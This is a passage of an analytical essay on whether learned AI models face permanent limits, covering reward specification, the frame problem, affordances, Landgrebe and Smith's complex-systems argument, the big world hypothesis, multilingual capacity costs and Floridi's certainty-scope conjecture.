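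The fifth condition therefore often fails because the state leaves out something about the past, and a richer state can repair it. The other conditions can fail even when the state includes a complete record of the past. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while averaging at most one complaint a day. Plan P earns $300 a day with two complaints, and plan Q earns $200 with one, so the company prefers Q. Now suppose the company mixes each plan equally with days off. P then averages $150 and one complaint a day, while Q averages $100 and half a complaint, so the company prefers P. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the company's preferences. Engineers can instead state the limit on complaints separately from the reward.

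Completeness is also a strong assumption. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals with incomparable values. A person may be unable to rank justice against mercy, yet not be indifferent between them. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines other difficult cases, including tasks that have several objectives, involve attitudes to risk, or concern what an agent could do rather than what it does.

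These results limit particular ways of stating a goal, but they don't show that a learned model cannot perform the task. A designer could train a network to imitate examples of a robot moving in straight lines, without writing a reward.

### Features that networks learn for themselves

Cameron Buckner replies to the worry that people have to supply a model's categories. *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) starts from an old puzzle about how people get a general idea of a triangle from particular triangles. Every triangle a person sees has definite angles and sides, but the general idea has to cover them all. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks solve a version of this puzzle through what he calls transformational abstraction. Each layer transforms the image so that position, size and angle matter less and different views of one kind of object become more alike.

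In a simplified example, a network applies a corner detector at four neighbouring positions. If a corner lies at the third position, the detector gives 0, 0, 1, 0, and the next layer keeps only the largest value, 1. If the corner moves to the second position, the detector gives 0, 1, 0, 0, and the next layer again keeps 1. After many rounds of detecting and combining, the network can respond to triangles almost anywhere in the image. Nobody has to define a corner for the network, although people often supply the final labels.

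This is a good answer to the claim that a learner can have only the categories its designers wrote down. But it doesn't raise the limit set by the camera, because the inequality applies to every layer. Keeping the largest value even discards the corner's exact position. The layers can still put information into a form that later layers can use, and a model may be far below its limit because it lacks information in that form.

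### Abstraction that adds something

The argument so far treats abstraction as removing detail. Stuart and Kozlov, in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, argue that scientists also practise what they call generative abstraction, in which a new target replaces the model's original one. They compare this to abstract painting, where a painter may start from a tree and remove details, but the finished picture is about something else.

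Their main scientific case comes from Nancy Nersessian's long study of how a neuroengineering laboratory worked. The researchers wanted to know how brains learn, so they grew neurons from mouse embryos in a dish with 60 electrodes. The neurons kept firing in bursts across the whole dish, which the researchers regarded as noise. One of them built a computer model of the dish, using published values for properties such as the number of connections between neurons. He could pause the model and measure every connection, which was impossible in the dish. When he displayed its activity as a network, the researchers could distinguish about ten kinds of burst. They began to study how bursts travelled, and later used what they learned to control dishes connected to a simulated moth and a mechanical arm.

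One researcher said of the bursts that "the information was always there". The case resembles Buckner's in that the model made existing information easier to use. The researcher also added facts from the literature, so the model did not depend on data from the dish alone. Both points are consistent with the data-processing inequality.

The change of target is the more original part of the argument. Stuart and Kozlov point out that restoring omitted details can make a generative abstraction worse. Adding features of a human liver cell, for example, would not improve a model of the smallest possible living cell. Omitting details is therefore a defect only when the model is still used to predict its original target. Finding patterns in a dish or a simulation doesn't establish that they occur in a living brain.

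### Whether a new sensor counts as scaling

The most direct objection to the claim that the original choices set a permanent cap is that new inputs can be added. In the example with four equally likely states, a second sensor might tell C from D but give the same reading for A and B. A learner could also use the first sensor to tell C from D by experiment, if it could push the system in a way that turned C into A and D into B.

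| What the learner receives | Bits about the state | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One reading from the first sensor | 1.5 | 75% |
| A thousand readings of the same state from the first sensor | 1.5 | 75% |
| One reading from the second sensor | 1.5 | 75% |
| One reading from each sensor | 2 | 100% |
| A reading from the first sensor, a push, and another reading | 2 | 100% |

Each sensor alone puts the same limit on what a model can capture, and combining the sensors removes that limit. The experiment also removes it, without adding a sensor, because the learner acts between readings.

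Whether this counts as scaling depends on what "more data" means. In a spreadsheet, extra rows are more examples of the same measurements, while a new column is a new measurement. One new column solves the problem in the example, even though extra rows never help. Under the definition used so far, adding rows is scaling, but changing the sensors is a change in the set-up.

The difference is less clear with text, however. A larger collection of web pages is more text, but some of the new pages may contain measurements that the old ones lacked. A general network can also accept images or sound with little change to its training method. Someone who believes in scaling could reasonably say that the method stayed the same and only the data grew.

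But if scaling includes every new sensor, experiment and objective, the claim that it removes limits means little more than that people can fix omissions once they find them. The more informative claim is that models will keep improving with more of the kinds of data they already receive. It is false for any task that depends on a distinction that is completely lost in the data.

The omission can itself be hard to find. A learner with only the first sensor sees the reading c occur with C half the time and with D the other half. It would see the same pattern if C and D were equally detectable in principle and pure chance picked between them after the reading. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases, so someone has to build another sensor or try a push without knowing whether there is anything to find.

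## The case that the world keeps producing what no fixed model foresaw

Even a system with every sensor it needs has to work out which of its facts matter. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, doubted that any set of rules could do this, because what matters depends on the situation and the situations a person can meet are endless. Later critics have added that the world keeps changing in ways nobody can predict, so a model fixed at one moment will eventually meet something it can't handle.

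### How a system finds the facts that matter

The difficulty first appeared in logic, where researchers called it the frame problem. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red chair blue and carries it into the garden. The program can deduce that the chair is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. A programmer could add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require almost 100,000 such rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved this version by formalizing the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change.

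Philosophers worry about a harder version of the problem. Suppose a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and has to update its facts. The cup has moved, and so has a spoon that was lying in it, but the temperature of the room hasn't changed. A robot with human-level knowledge can't recheck millions of facts after every movement. It can't simply check the relevant ones either, because relevance depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf where the cup stood is now bare. Dreyfus saw a regress, since the robot has to pick out relevant features to recognise its context, but needs a wider context to tell which features are relevant.

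People forget the spoon too, so an engineer could settle for rough rules and some mistakes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that someone still has to decide what the rough rules should ignore. That is a serious problem if a programmer has to write the rules, but training offers another way to get them. The networks behind most language models assign a weight to every earlier token in view as they process each token, and the weights depend on parameters adjusted during training on an enormous number of examples. The network doesn't have to identify its context first, so the regress never starts. Some philosophers think a version of the frame problem arises for neural networks anyway, and they may be right about unusual situations. A network learns what tends to matter in its training examples, and something else may matter in a case unlike any of them.

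### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that such cases will always arise because nobody can say in advance what objects might be good for. A screwdriver drives screws, but it can also open a can of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Roli and colleagues call these possibilities affordances, meaning what the surroundings offer an agent with a particular goal. They describe the list of uses as indefinite, though not necessarily infinite, because nobody can write it down beforehand or deduce one use from another. For example, knowing that an engine block is heavy enough to hold down paper isn't enough to deduce that it has a corner hard enough to crack a coconut.

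Roli and colleagues then argue that a computer program works by deduction from a predefined ontology, a stock of objects, properties and relations. It can combine these in new ways, like someone building with Lego bricks. Once the builder also has sticky tape and a knife, the possibilities no longer follow from the shapes of the bricks. They conclude that no algorithm running on an ordinary computer can have general intelligence, because general intelligence requires finding new affordances.

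The lack of a complete list doesn't by itself prove the conclusion. Nobody can list all the sums in arithmetic, yet the schoolbook method can add any two numbers it is given. Roli and colleagues would answer that numbers, unlike the uses of an engine block, form a well-defined set. A better reply draws on their own discussion of planning programs, where they grant that a program could work out how to crack coconuts with an engine block from three facts: the block has rigid, sharp corners, such corners break breakable things, and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is specific to that use. A system with many thousands of such general facts could find uses its programmers never thought of. Roli and colleagues would not count such a use as truly new, because it was implicit in the facts. By that standard few human inventions are new either, since people also work out what a hard corner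 will do from what they know about hard things.

Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, tested how well people and language models handle unfamiliar uses of objects. They wrote 20 new problems in which the usual tool was missing, such as driving in a nail without a hammer. Each problem offered four objects. Two had some association with the usual tool but wouldn't work, such as a screwdriver. One was unrelated but would work, such as a saucepan, and one was irrelevant. A system that relied on which words tend to occur together would probably pick the screwdriver. The 100 human participants chose correctly about 86% of the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 85% when instructed to assess each object before choosing, but about 12 points below the humans when it had to answer at once. The older GPT-3.5 did far worse. In a second experiment, adding five objects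 made both people and models less accurate.

These results count against the claim that a model can't handle a use it has never seen, though the models only had to recognise a suitable object among a few. Roli and colleagues are more concerned with a robot that has a coconut and an engine block but gets no suggestions for using them. They argue that it could find the solution only by luck, because the early steps bring no sign of progress. That is plausible for a robot that starts with no knowledge, but one that already knows what hard corners do has an idea of what to try first, as a person does.

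Roli and colleagues concede that whenever an organism does something a formal model left out, someone can extend the model to include it, though they add that this process never ends. This describes a limit on each model, because no single behaviour has to be missing from every model.

### Whether relevance requires a living thing

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) put more emphasis on goals in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They say organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined, while algorithms operate in small worlds, where someone has already defined the problem. An algorithm that looks for the relevant features needs a space to search, and choosing that space is another problem that needs its own search space. This is close to Dreyfus's regress. Jaeger and colleagues think organisms escape it because they have goals of their own. A living cell has to keep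 rebuilding itself or die, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas nothing is good or bad for a program.

Their simplest example weakens this contrast. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Jaeger and colleagues count this as basic relevance realization, even though the bacterium intends nothing and only responds automatically, in a way that evolution shaped by trial and error. Training also shapes a network's responses by trial and error. If the difference is that the bacterium acts on its own behalf, the argument is about whose goals a system serves and leaves open which tasks it can do. For example, a navigation program can find a good route even though it has no goals of its own.

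*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) explicitly argues that algorithms lack the circular, many-levelled organization of living things however large the model, and so cannot reach general intelligence, which would be a limit common to all of them. But Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process, and deny only that they can capture all of it. Roli and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could tell a good enough mimic from a real agent by its behaviour, and answer that their account explains living things better. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a task at which the mimic must fail.

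### From complex systems to the impossibility of general AI

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (a different philosopher from Brian Cantwell Smith) defend the most sweeping conclusion, at book length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument, which has roughly this form:

1. A machine with general intelligence would have to cope with open-ended situations, such as conversation on any subject.
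2. People can do this because a human being in a natural and social environment is a complex system. Such a system evolves, never settles into equilibrium, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. A computer can therefore reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate model of it.
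4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, either by writing equations or by training on data.
5. Therefore no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical. One objection to them draws on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles as well as the brain's surroundings. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to copy a brain particle by particle, but developers of language models aren't trying to do that.

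For learned models, the fourth premise depends on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average along one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Landgrebe and Smith borrow the example of a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all possible players grows by 5% a round, reaching about 131 times the stake after 100 rounds. But a player with the typical 50 wins and 50 losses has about half a cent left of every dollar. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, that data from actual use will therefore always differ from the training data, and that a low training error guarantees nothing about the future. They add that the universal approximation theorem can't help, because it assumes a fixed function to approximate.

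Their own example shows that non-ergodicity and changing data are separate things. The multipliers and their probabilities never change, so a learner that watched a few hundred rounds could estimate them and work out both averages. Landgrebe and Smith do warn that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. But a process can be non-ergodic without any change in its rules, and it is the change in rules that harms a learner. The fourth premise therefore needs a further claim, that the rules of human life change so quickly and thoroughly that earlier experience stops being useful. Some do change, but grammar, gravity and hunger stay much the same from year to year.

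The third premise has a different problem. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, a physical system can respond well to a process without an adequate model of it, and they need a reason why a computer can't. A computer might not have to reproduce the brain to do this, because a program can often do a job without modelling whatever did it before. A calculator, for example, divides numbers without a model of a bank clerk. They also argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole human system, since drugs or disease that disturb one part of the brain can impair the mind. This shows that a brain depends on its own parts, but not that anything intelligent must have the same parts.

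### Whether an approximate model is enough

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial imitation of the mind to a weather forecast's partial imitation of the weather. The comparison supports their critics at least as much. Forecasts omit nearly everything about the air and lose accuracy after some days, partly because weather is chaotic, yet sailors are right to rely on them.

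So the fourth premise depends heavily on what "adequate" means. If an adequate model has to reproduce everything a human would do, the premise is easy to believe, but general intelligence doesn't require that, since no person can reproduce another person's behaviour either. If the model only has to do human tasks about as well as people do, an approximation might be enough, and we can only find out by experiment.

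The record since 2019 doesn't favor the premise. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that machine learning could not be extended to cope with human dialogue, except in highly restricted contexts. Chatbots now hold conversations on almost any subject. They make mistakes, so someone can still maintain that they haven't mastered dialogue "in its full generality", but they are no longer restricted to narrow contexts.

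Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe language models as partial models that are computable and get syntax mostly right. They attribute much of the models' success on benchmarks to leaked test questions and flawed tests, but accept that bad tests don't prove their thesis. They also predict that properly renewed tests will show that models can't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because chatbots cope with long questions, most of which have never appeared anywhere before. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences of a new kind, but no one can test that prediction until they specify what makes a kind new.

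Roli and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was the leading language model, objected that deep learning also has a predefined ontology, though an unwritten one, because designers choose the variables and the objective. This set-up limit, which sensors and rewards impose, is real, but text is a very permissive variable. A person can describe the coconut trick to a language model in a sentence without adding anything to the model's list of possible inputs.

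### Theories and proofs that go beyond the data

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who teach in business schools, argue that AI predicts from past data, whereas people can form a theory that the data don't yet support and then act to produce the evidence. One of their main examples is powered flight. Around 1900, many eminent scientists thought it impossible or very distant, but the Wright brothers divided it into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering, and worked on each. A model trained to predict the writing of 1900 would probably have reproduced the sceptics' view.

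That seems right for a model whose only task is to continue existing text. But the Wrights needed data too. In 1901 they tested up to 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel, using their theory to decide what to measure. A learned system that can propose an experiment, run it and learn from the result can draw on more than past data, and its makers can reward it for results rather than for agreement with the literature. Theories that run ahead of the data also look better in hindsight than they should, since plenty of other inventors were just as confident about machines that never flew.

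Mathematics is a cleaner test of novelty because a proof needs no new measurements. Roli and colleagues claim that mathematical discovery depends on insights that are not algorithmic. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his proof of Fermat's last theorem to stumbling about in a dark room until he found the light switch, then entering the next dark room. Yet GPT-6 Astra has solved two open Erdős problems, and on 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

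Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web, so those are still only claims. A successful Lean check shows only that a conclusion follows from the definitions as written. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the definitions express the intended problem, whether the result was already known, and whether it is interesting.

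If mathematicians confirm that even a few dozen of the checked results are new and substantial, it will be hard to argue that such discoveries require something no algorithm has. That confirmation would matter less for the argument about engine blocks, because the search for proofs happens inside a space that people have already defined, and nobody has defined such a space for the uses of physical objects. Every proof in a fixed formal language is a finite string of symbols, so a program could in principle find it by trying all strings in order of length. That would take impossibly long, which is why finding proofs in practice is still an achievement.

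### A world bigger than the learner

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" is the classic case for scaling, also helped state a limit on fixed models. In 2024 he and Khurram Javed proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Sutton and Javed expect this to remain true even though computing power grows exponentially. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a general reason, which is that an agent is part of its world and so always has less capacity than the world does. Other people's computers are also part of the world, so better hardware can make the world more complicated.

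An agent that is too small to learn a perfect fixed solution can instead keep adjusting an approximate one, which researchers call tracking. For example, a machine might give out red and blue balls, with each ball 90% likely to be red for 100 draws, then 90% likely to be blue for the next 100, and so on. A model that always guesses the same colour is right half the time in the long run. A rule that guesses the most common colour among the last five balls is right about 87% of the time. If the machine starts giving out mostly green balls for the first time, the rule will be guessing green within a few draws, even though nobody listed green as a possibility in advance.

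This rule is itself a fixed algorithm, so a program can stay the same while its behaviour changes. Similarly, a language model with fixed parameters can correctly use a word the user invented a few lines earlier. The argument from novelty therefore shows a limit on models whose responses are fixed, but it doesn't show that a system that keeps learning must fail at any particular thing.

Tracking also has limits. The rule can't predict the first green ball, though neither can a person. If the colours switched every three draws, predictions based on the last five balls would often be wrong, and if the camera couldn't tell green from blue, the rule would never detect the change. A system that uses the rule can also learn from a mistake only if the mistake doesn't destroy it.

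*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which different models converge on the same representation of reality as they grow. If that is right, a large enough model might learn how the world works once and apply that knowledge anywhere. The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because even a model with perfect general knowledge would have to keep taking in facts about its current situation.

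Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the practical task as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Discarding the right information is hard, and a network that trains on new material often loses skills it had before. Developers partly get around this by training new models on fresh data, which is ordinary scaling, and by giving models notes and search tools. Any system with a finite memory will still leave out most of the world at any given time, but no particular part has to be left out permanently.

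## Whether learned models must also trade breadth for precision or certainty

A learned model has to fit everything it covers into a finite memory, so it could have to give something up for breadth even if no task is permanently beyond it. Levins thought that hand-written models sacrifice precision or realism for generality, and Matthewson and Weisberg showed that this is partly true when one range of values has to serve many targets. Their arguments are about scientific models, which neural networks don't much resemble. Nobody writes a neural network's equations to describe a process in the world, and its parameters don't represent birth rates or food shortages.

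### What kind of model a neural network is

On one view in the philosophy of science, neural networks work like toy models, which are very simple and highly idealized models such as Schelling's checkerboard. Neural networks can have billions of parameters, but like toy models, they can be informative despite being very unlike their targets. A well-known network for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer, treats photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels as grids of numbers, and nothing in it resembles skin. On this view, resemblance doesn't matter as long as someone knows how to get from facts about the model to true claims about the target, just as a person who can reverse the colours of a photographic negative can learn as much from it as from the print.

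Like toy models, networks by themselves show only how something could happen. If the melanoma network relies on a certain pattern of pigment, that pattern may be a sign of the disease, but doctors need evidence from outside the network to find out whether it has anything to do with cancer.

The comparison works better for explanation than for prediction. Schelling's board doesn't forecast what will happen in any city, whereas the melanoma network classifies individual moles, and a biopsy can check each result. In Elliott-Graves's terms, the network is a general model rather than a generic one, because people apply it to many actual targets.

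Ladyman and Nefdt's *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* starts from points most philosophers of science accept. Models are approximate, leave things out, and can predict a phenomenon without representing its causes. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system still predicted the positions of the planets to several significant figures. By this standard, a language model is clearly a good model of the text it learned from.

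Ladyman and Nefdt argue that a language model is also a model of some aspects of language itself. They say it captures part of what they call modal structure, meaning patterns in what could or could not occur as well as in what did. Part of their evidence is an experiment on grammatical agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time when as many as four distracting words came between the subject and the verb. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's model of the solar system, which had the Earth at the centre, and Kepler's, which got the orbits right but left out the forces. They don't claim that the models work as human minds do.

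If they are right, learned models are scientific models in the ordinary sense, and the trade-offs should apply to them too. A network that represents few causes has little causal detail to lose by becoming more general, but it could still lose precision.

### Many precise models in one

The biologist with five populations had to describe them all with one range of growth rates, but a network can treat each population separately. Suppose it receives two counts of a population, one at the start and one a time unit later. If the population keeps growing at the same rate, its size after ten time units will be

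$$N(10)=N(0)\left(\frac{N(1)}{N(0)}\right)^{10}$$

A population that grows from 1,000 to 1,507 has a growth rate of 0.41, and the formula forecasts about 60-fold growth. For one that grows from 1,000 to 2,226, the rate is 0.80 and the forecast is about 3,000-fold. The same formula gives a precise forecast for each population, and it works equally well for a sixth that nobody has studied. A network trained on enough growth records could learn something close to this formula. Language models do something similar when they infer a document's language, subject and style from its first few lines.

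This doesn't refute Matthewson and Weisberg, because the two counts give the formula extra information about each population. The formula's precision therefore depends on how good the counts are. The table gives forecasts for a population that will actually grow 148-fold over the ten time units.

| What the network receives | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Only that the population is one of the five | 60-fold to 2,981-fold |
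| An exact first count, and a count after one time unit that may be 5% off | 89-fold to 242-fold |
| An exact first count, and a count after five time units that may be 5% off | 134-fold to 164-fold |
| Two exact counts | 148-fold |

The first row shows a set-up limit, which a count can move but a larger network can't.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a generalist with no excess loss on a mixture of tasks has none on any task in the mixture, so it matches every specialist. Excess loss is the amount by which a model's loss on a task exceeds the lowest loss possible. It is never negative, so its average across the tasks can be zero only if it is zero on each of them. A specialist can treat two situations as the same without doing worse on its own task, but it will then do worse than the generalist on any task where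 the difference matters.

So a model loses no precision by being broad if it has enough evidence to tell cases apart and enough capacity to store what it has learned about each. But every real model has some excess loss, and the theorem doesn't establish how much capacity is enough.

### What breadth costs in practice

A model should lose most from breadth when the things it learns have nothing in common. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* with phonebooks of 80,000 random entries, each pairing a six-letter name with a 22-digit number. The numbers in one phonebook contain about 5.8 million bits, and the network had to memorize them with only 12.9 million parameters. They trained the network on two phonebooks together for a while, then made two copies and trained each copy on one phonebook.

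When the two phonebooks were identical, more joint training was always better. When they shared half their entries or none, accuracy was highest with 20% to 40% of the training done jointly, then fell towards zero as the joint portion grew, because one network couldn't hold both books. The decline was similar when training lasted twice as long. A network with more parameters could hold two phonebooks, but would run out of room at some larger number.

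Real subjects have more in common than random phone numbers do. The most thorough measurements concern languages. Adding languages to a model of fixed size can reduce its performance, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) reports results from more than 8,400 small models with up to 45 million parameters. As the datasets grew, adding other languages began to hurt performance in both common and rare languages, probably because the models ran out of capacity.

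Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the cost with 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They extended the 2022 scaling formula to include the number of languages. In the notation used earlier, their version is

$$L(K,N,D)=E+\frac{A\,K^{\varphi}}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,K^{\psi}}{D^{b}}$$

Here K is the number of languages (not Kolmogorov complexity), and D is the number of training tokens in the language being tested. With one language, the formula is the same as the old one. The fitted φ is 0.11, so adding languages increases the loss that comes from a model's finite size. The fitted ψ is −0.04, so adding languages slightly reduces the loss that comes from finite data, because what a model learns from one language helps it with others.

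Longpre and colleagues used these exponents to calculate the most compute-efficient way to add languages without raising the loss in any of them. Quadrupling the number of languages requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text. The other rows of the table apply the same formula.

| Increase in languages | Size of one model | Total training text | Text per language | Training computation | Total size of separate models |
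|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 17% less | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 32% less | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 16 times | 2.0 times | 7.5 times | 53% less | 14.7 times | 16 times |

The last column shows the effect of keeping the original model and training others like it for the new languages. Four such models would need four times the computation and storage of one. A single broad model takes slightly less computation to train than the four together and much less storage, but each use takes about 1.4 times as much computation as using one of the smaller models. The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of the text and that no text repeats, which is unrealistic for languages with little written material.

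In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) found no significant curse of multilinguality. They trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages got a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

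The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 375 extra languages make up little of the web, so in their natural proportions they need little of the model's capacity. Foroutan and colleagues also measured the effect on English, which kept all its training text, while the calculation in the table requires every language to do as well as before. Longpre and colleagues also found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation that some parameters serve only one language, so small models run out of capacity first and large ones may show little effect.

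More training data doesn't always make up for a model's limited capacity. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested a model that turns informal spellings such as "u" into standard ones. With twelve languages, its performance fell by about 40%, even though the total amount of training text grew with each language. When the total was held fixed, performance fell by about 52%. A larger model can help. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages lowered their scores on all five benchmarks, but a larger version recovered the losses and got the best score on every one.

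Similar languages usually interfere with each other less. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages, the average transfer score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, where zero means that the languages neither help nor hinder each other. This fits Matthewson's claim that generality requires a greater sacrifice when the targets differ more. The pixel models are an exception, since new languages in a familiar script hurt their performance as much as new scripts did. Longpre and colleagues suspect that a shared script helps mainly because the languages then share pieces of words. Pixel models read images, so they have no list of word pieces for languages to share.

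Models may also lose more performance than they have to as languages are added. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then take the same extra capacity as going from 100 to 1,000. The proof covers how the representations are arranged, not the storage of each language's vocabulary, and the paper also found that real models get worse with more languages.

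### Generalists and specialists with the same budget

Goldfeder and colleagues predicted that specialists would beat a generalist with the same resources. Seto and colleagues tested something close to this. They sorted ordinary web text by topic into 16 groups, trained one model on all of it, and then trained 16 copies of that model further, each on one group. A separate program, the router, sent each question to the copy whose group it most resembled. For comparison, they trained a single general model with the same total computation.

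The specialists did 1.5% to 2% better across eight question-answering benchmarks. On five specialised kinds of text, including legal opinions and scientific papers, their perplexity (a measure of uncertainty about the next token) was on average 9.33% better.

But these specialists trained mostly on general data. In the largest run with models of 1.3 billion parameters, the shared phase used 340 billion of the 720 billion tokens in the training budget. That left about 24 billion for each copy, so about 93% of each specialist's training was on data from all topics. Specialists of this size that trained only on their own topic from the start did much worse than the general model.

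The budgets were equal only in training computation. Sixteen copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model hold about 21 billion parameters in total, so the specialists also had far more room to store facts. When the researchers kept only two copies for each benchmark, accuracy fell by around 1%. The result supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view that specialising is valuable, but it doesn't support training narrowly from the beginning.

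Whether it helps to start narrow also depends on how much data is available for the task. Longpre and colleagues compared two ways to build a model for a single language: training from scratch and further training an existing multilingual model. Starting from the multilingual model was usually better when training on fewer than 144 billion tokens, and starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. In between, the better choice depended on the language. With enough data, a specialized model does better without the broad start, but most of the world's languages have nowhere near that much text available.

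### Floridi's conjecture about certainty

Precision isn't the only thing that breadth might cost. A forecast that a population will grow somewhere between 1-fold and a million-fold is very imprecise but almost certain to be right. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed that broad AI systems have to give up certainty. He defined certainty C and scope S for a system M as

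$$C(M)=1-\sup_{x\in I}\Pr\left[f_M(x)\neq \mathrm{Spec}(x)\right]$$

$$S(M)=K(I)+K(O)$$

I is the set of possible inputs and O the set of possible outputs. For an input x, f_M(x) is the system's answer and Spec(x) is the correct one. The symbol "sup" picks out the highest probability of error on any input, so C measures reliability in the worst case. K now means Kolmogorov complexity again (the length of the shortest program). The conjecture is that every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

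$$C(M)\cdot S(M)\le k$$

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that is the same for all systems.

If this were true, a system with perfect certainty would have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope would make some errors that training could not remove. Floridi's examples are a calculator for single-digit numbers, which has little scope and never fails, and GPT-4, which has enormous scope and sometimes fails. He supports the conjecture with older results, such as the fact that no procedure can verify every possible program. These results make the general idea plausible, but none implies the inequality. Floridi suspects it may be only an empirical regularity.

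The worst case is a harsh standard for certainty. A chatbot that answers a million questions perfectly but always fails on one other has a certainty of zero, the same as a chatbot that fails on all of them. Many requests, such as asking for a poem, also have no single correct answer.

In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) objected that engineers could never test the inequality on a real system because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A few months later, *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) disproved the inequality for two standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity, since Floridi hadn't specified which he meant.

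In the prefix version, no valid program can be the beginning of a longer valid program. The empty program, which has no bits at all, is the beginning of every program, so a machine that accepted it could run nothing else. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit, K(I) and K(O) are each at least 1, and S is at least 2. But if C is at least one half, the conjecture requires

$$S(M)\le\frac{k}{C(M)}\le 2k<2$$

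which is a contradiction. On this reading, no system the conjecture covers could be right even half the time on its hardest input. Floridi's own calculator, with a certainty of 1 and a scope of at least 2, breaks the rule.

The plain version allows the empty program, so this argument doesn't work there. Immediato instead constructs a counterexample. There are only finitely many programs below any given length but infinitely many finite sets of outputs, so for any number, some output set has a greater complexity. Given such a set and any rule that assigns a correct output to each input, a system that looks up the answers never makes a mistake. C is therefore 1, and S can be arbitrarily large. For instance, if the correct response to every input is the same random 1,000-digit number, a program that prints it has perfect certainty and a scope of about 3,300 bits. The same construction also gives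 a counterexample for any larger value of k.

Floridi could reply that a lookup table isn't "sufficiently expressive". Immediato answers that a definition strict enough to exclude all such finite systems would also exclude the systems that motivated the conjecture. Even without the counterexamples, the inequality would be far stronger than the intuition behind it, which is only that broad systems make some mistakes. A system with a scope of 1,000 bits would need a certainty below 0.001, so on some input it would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

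### What survives of the intuition

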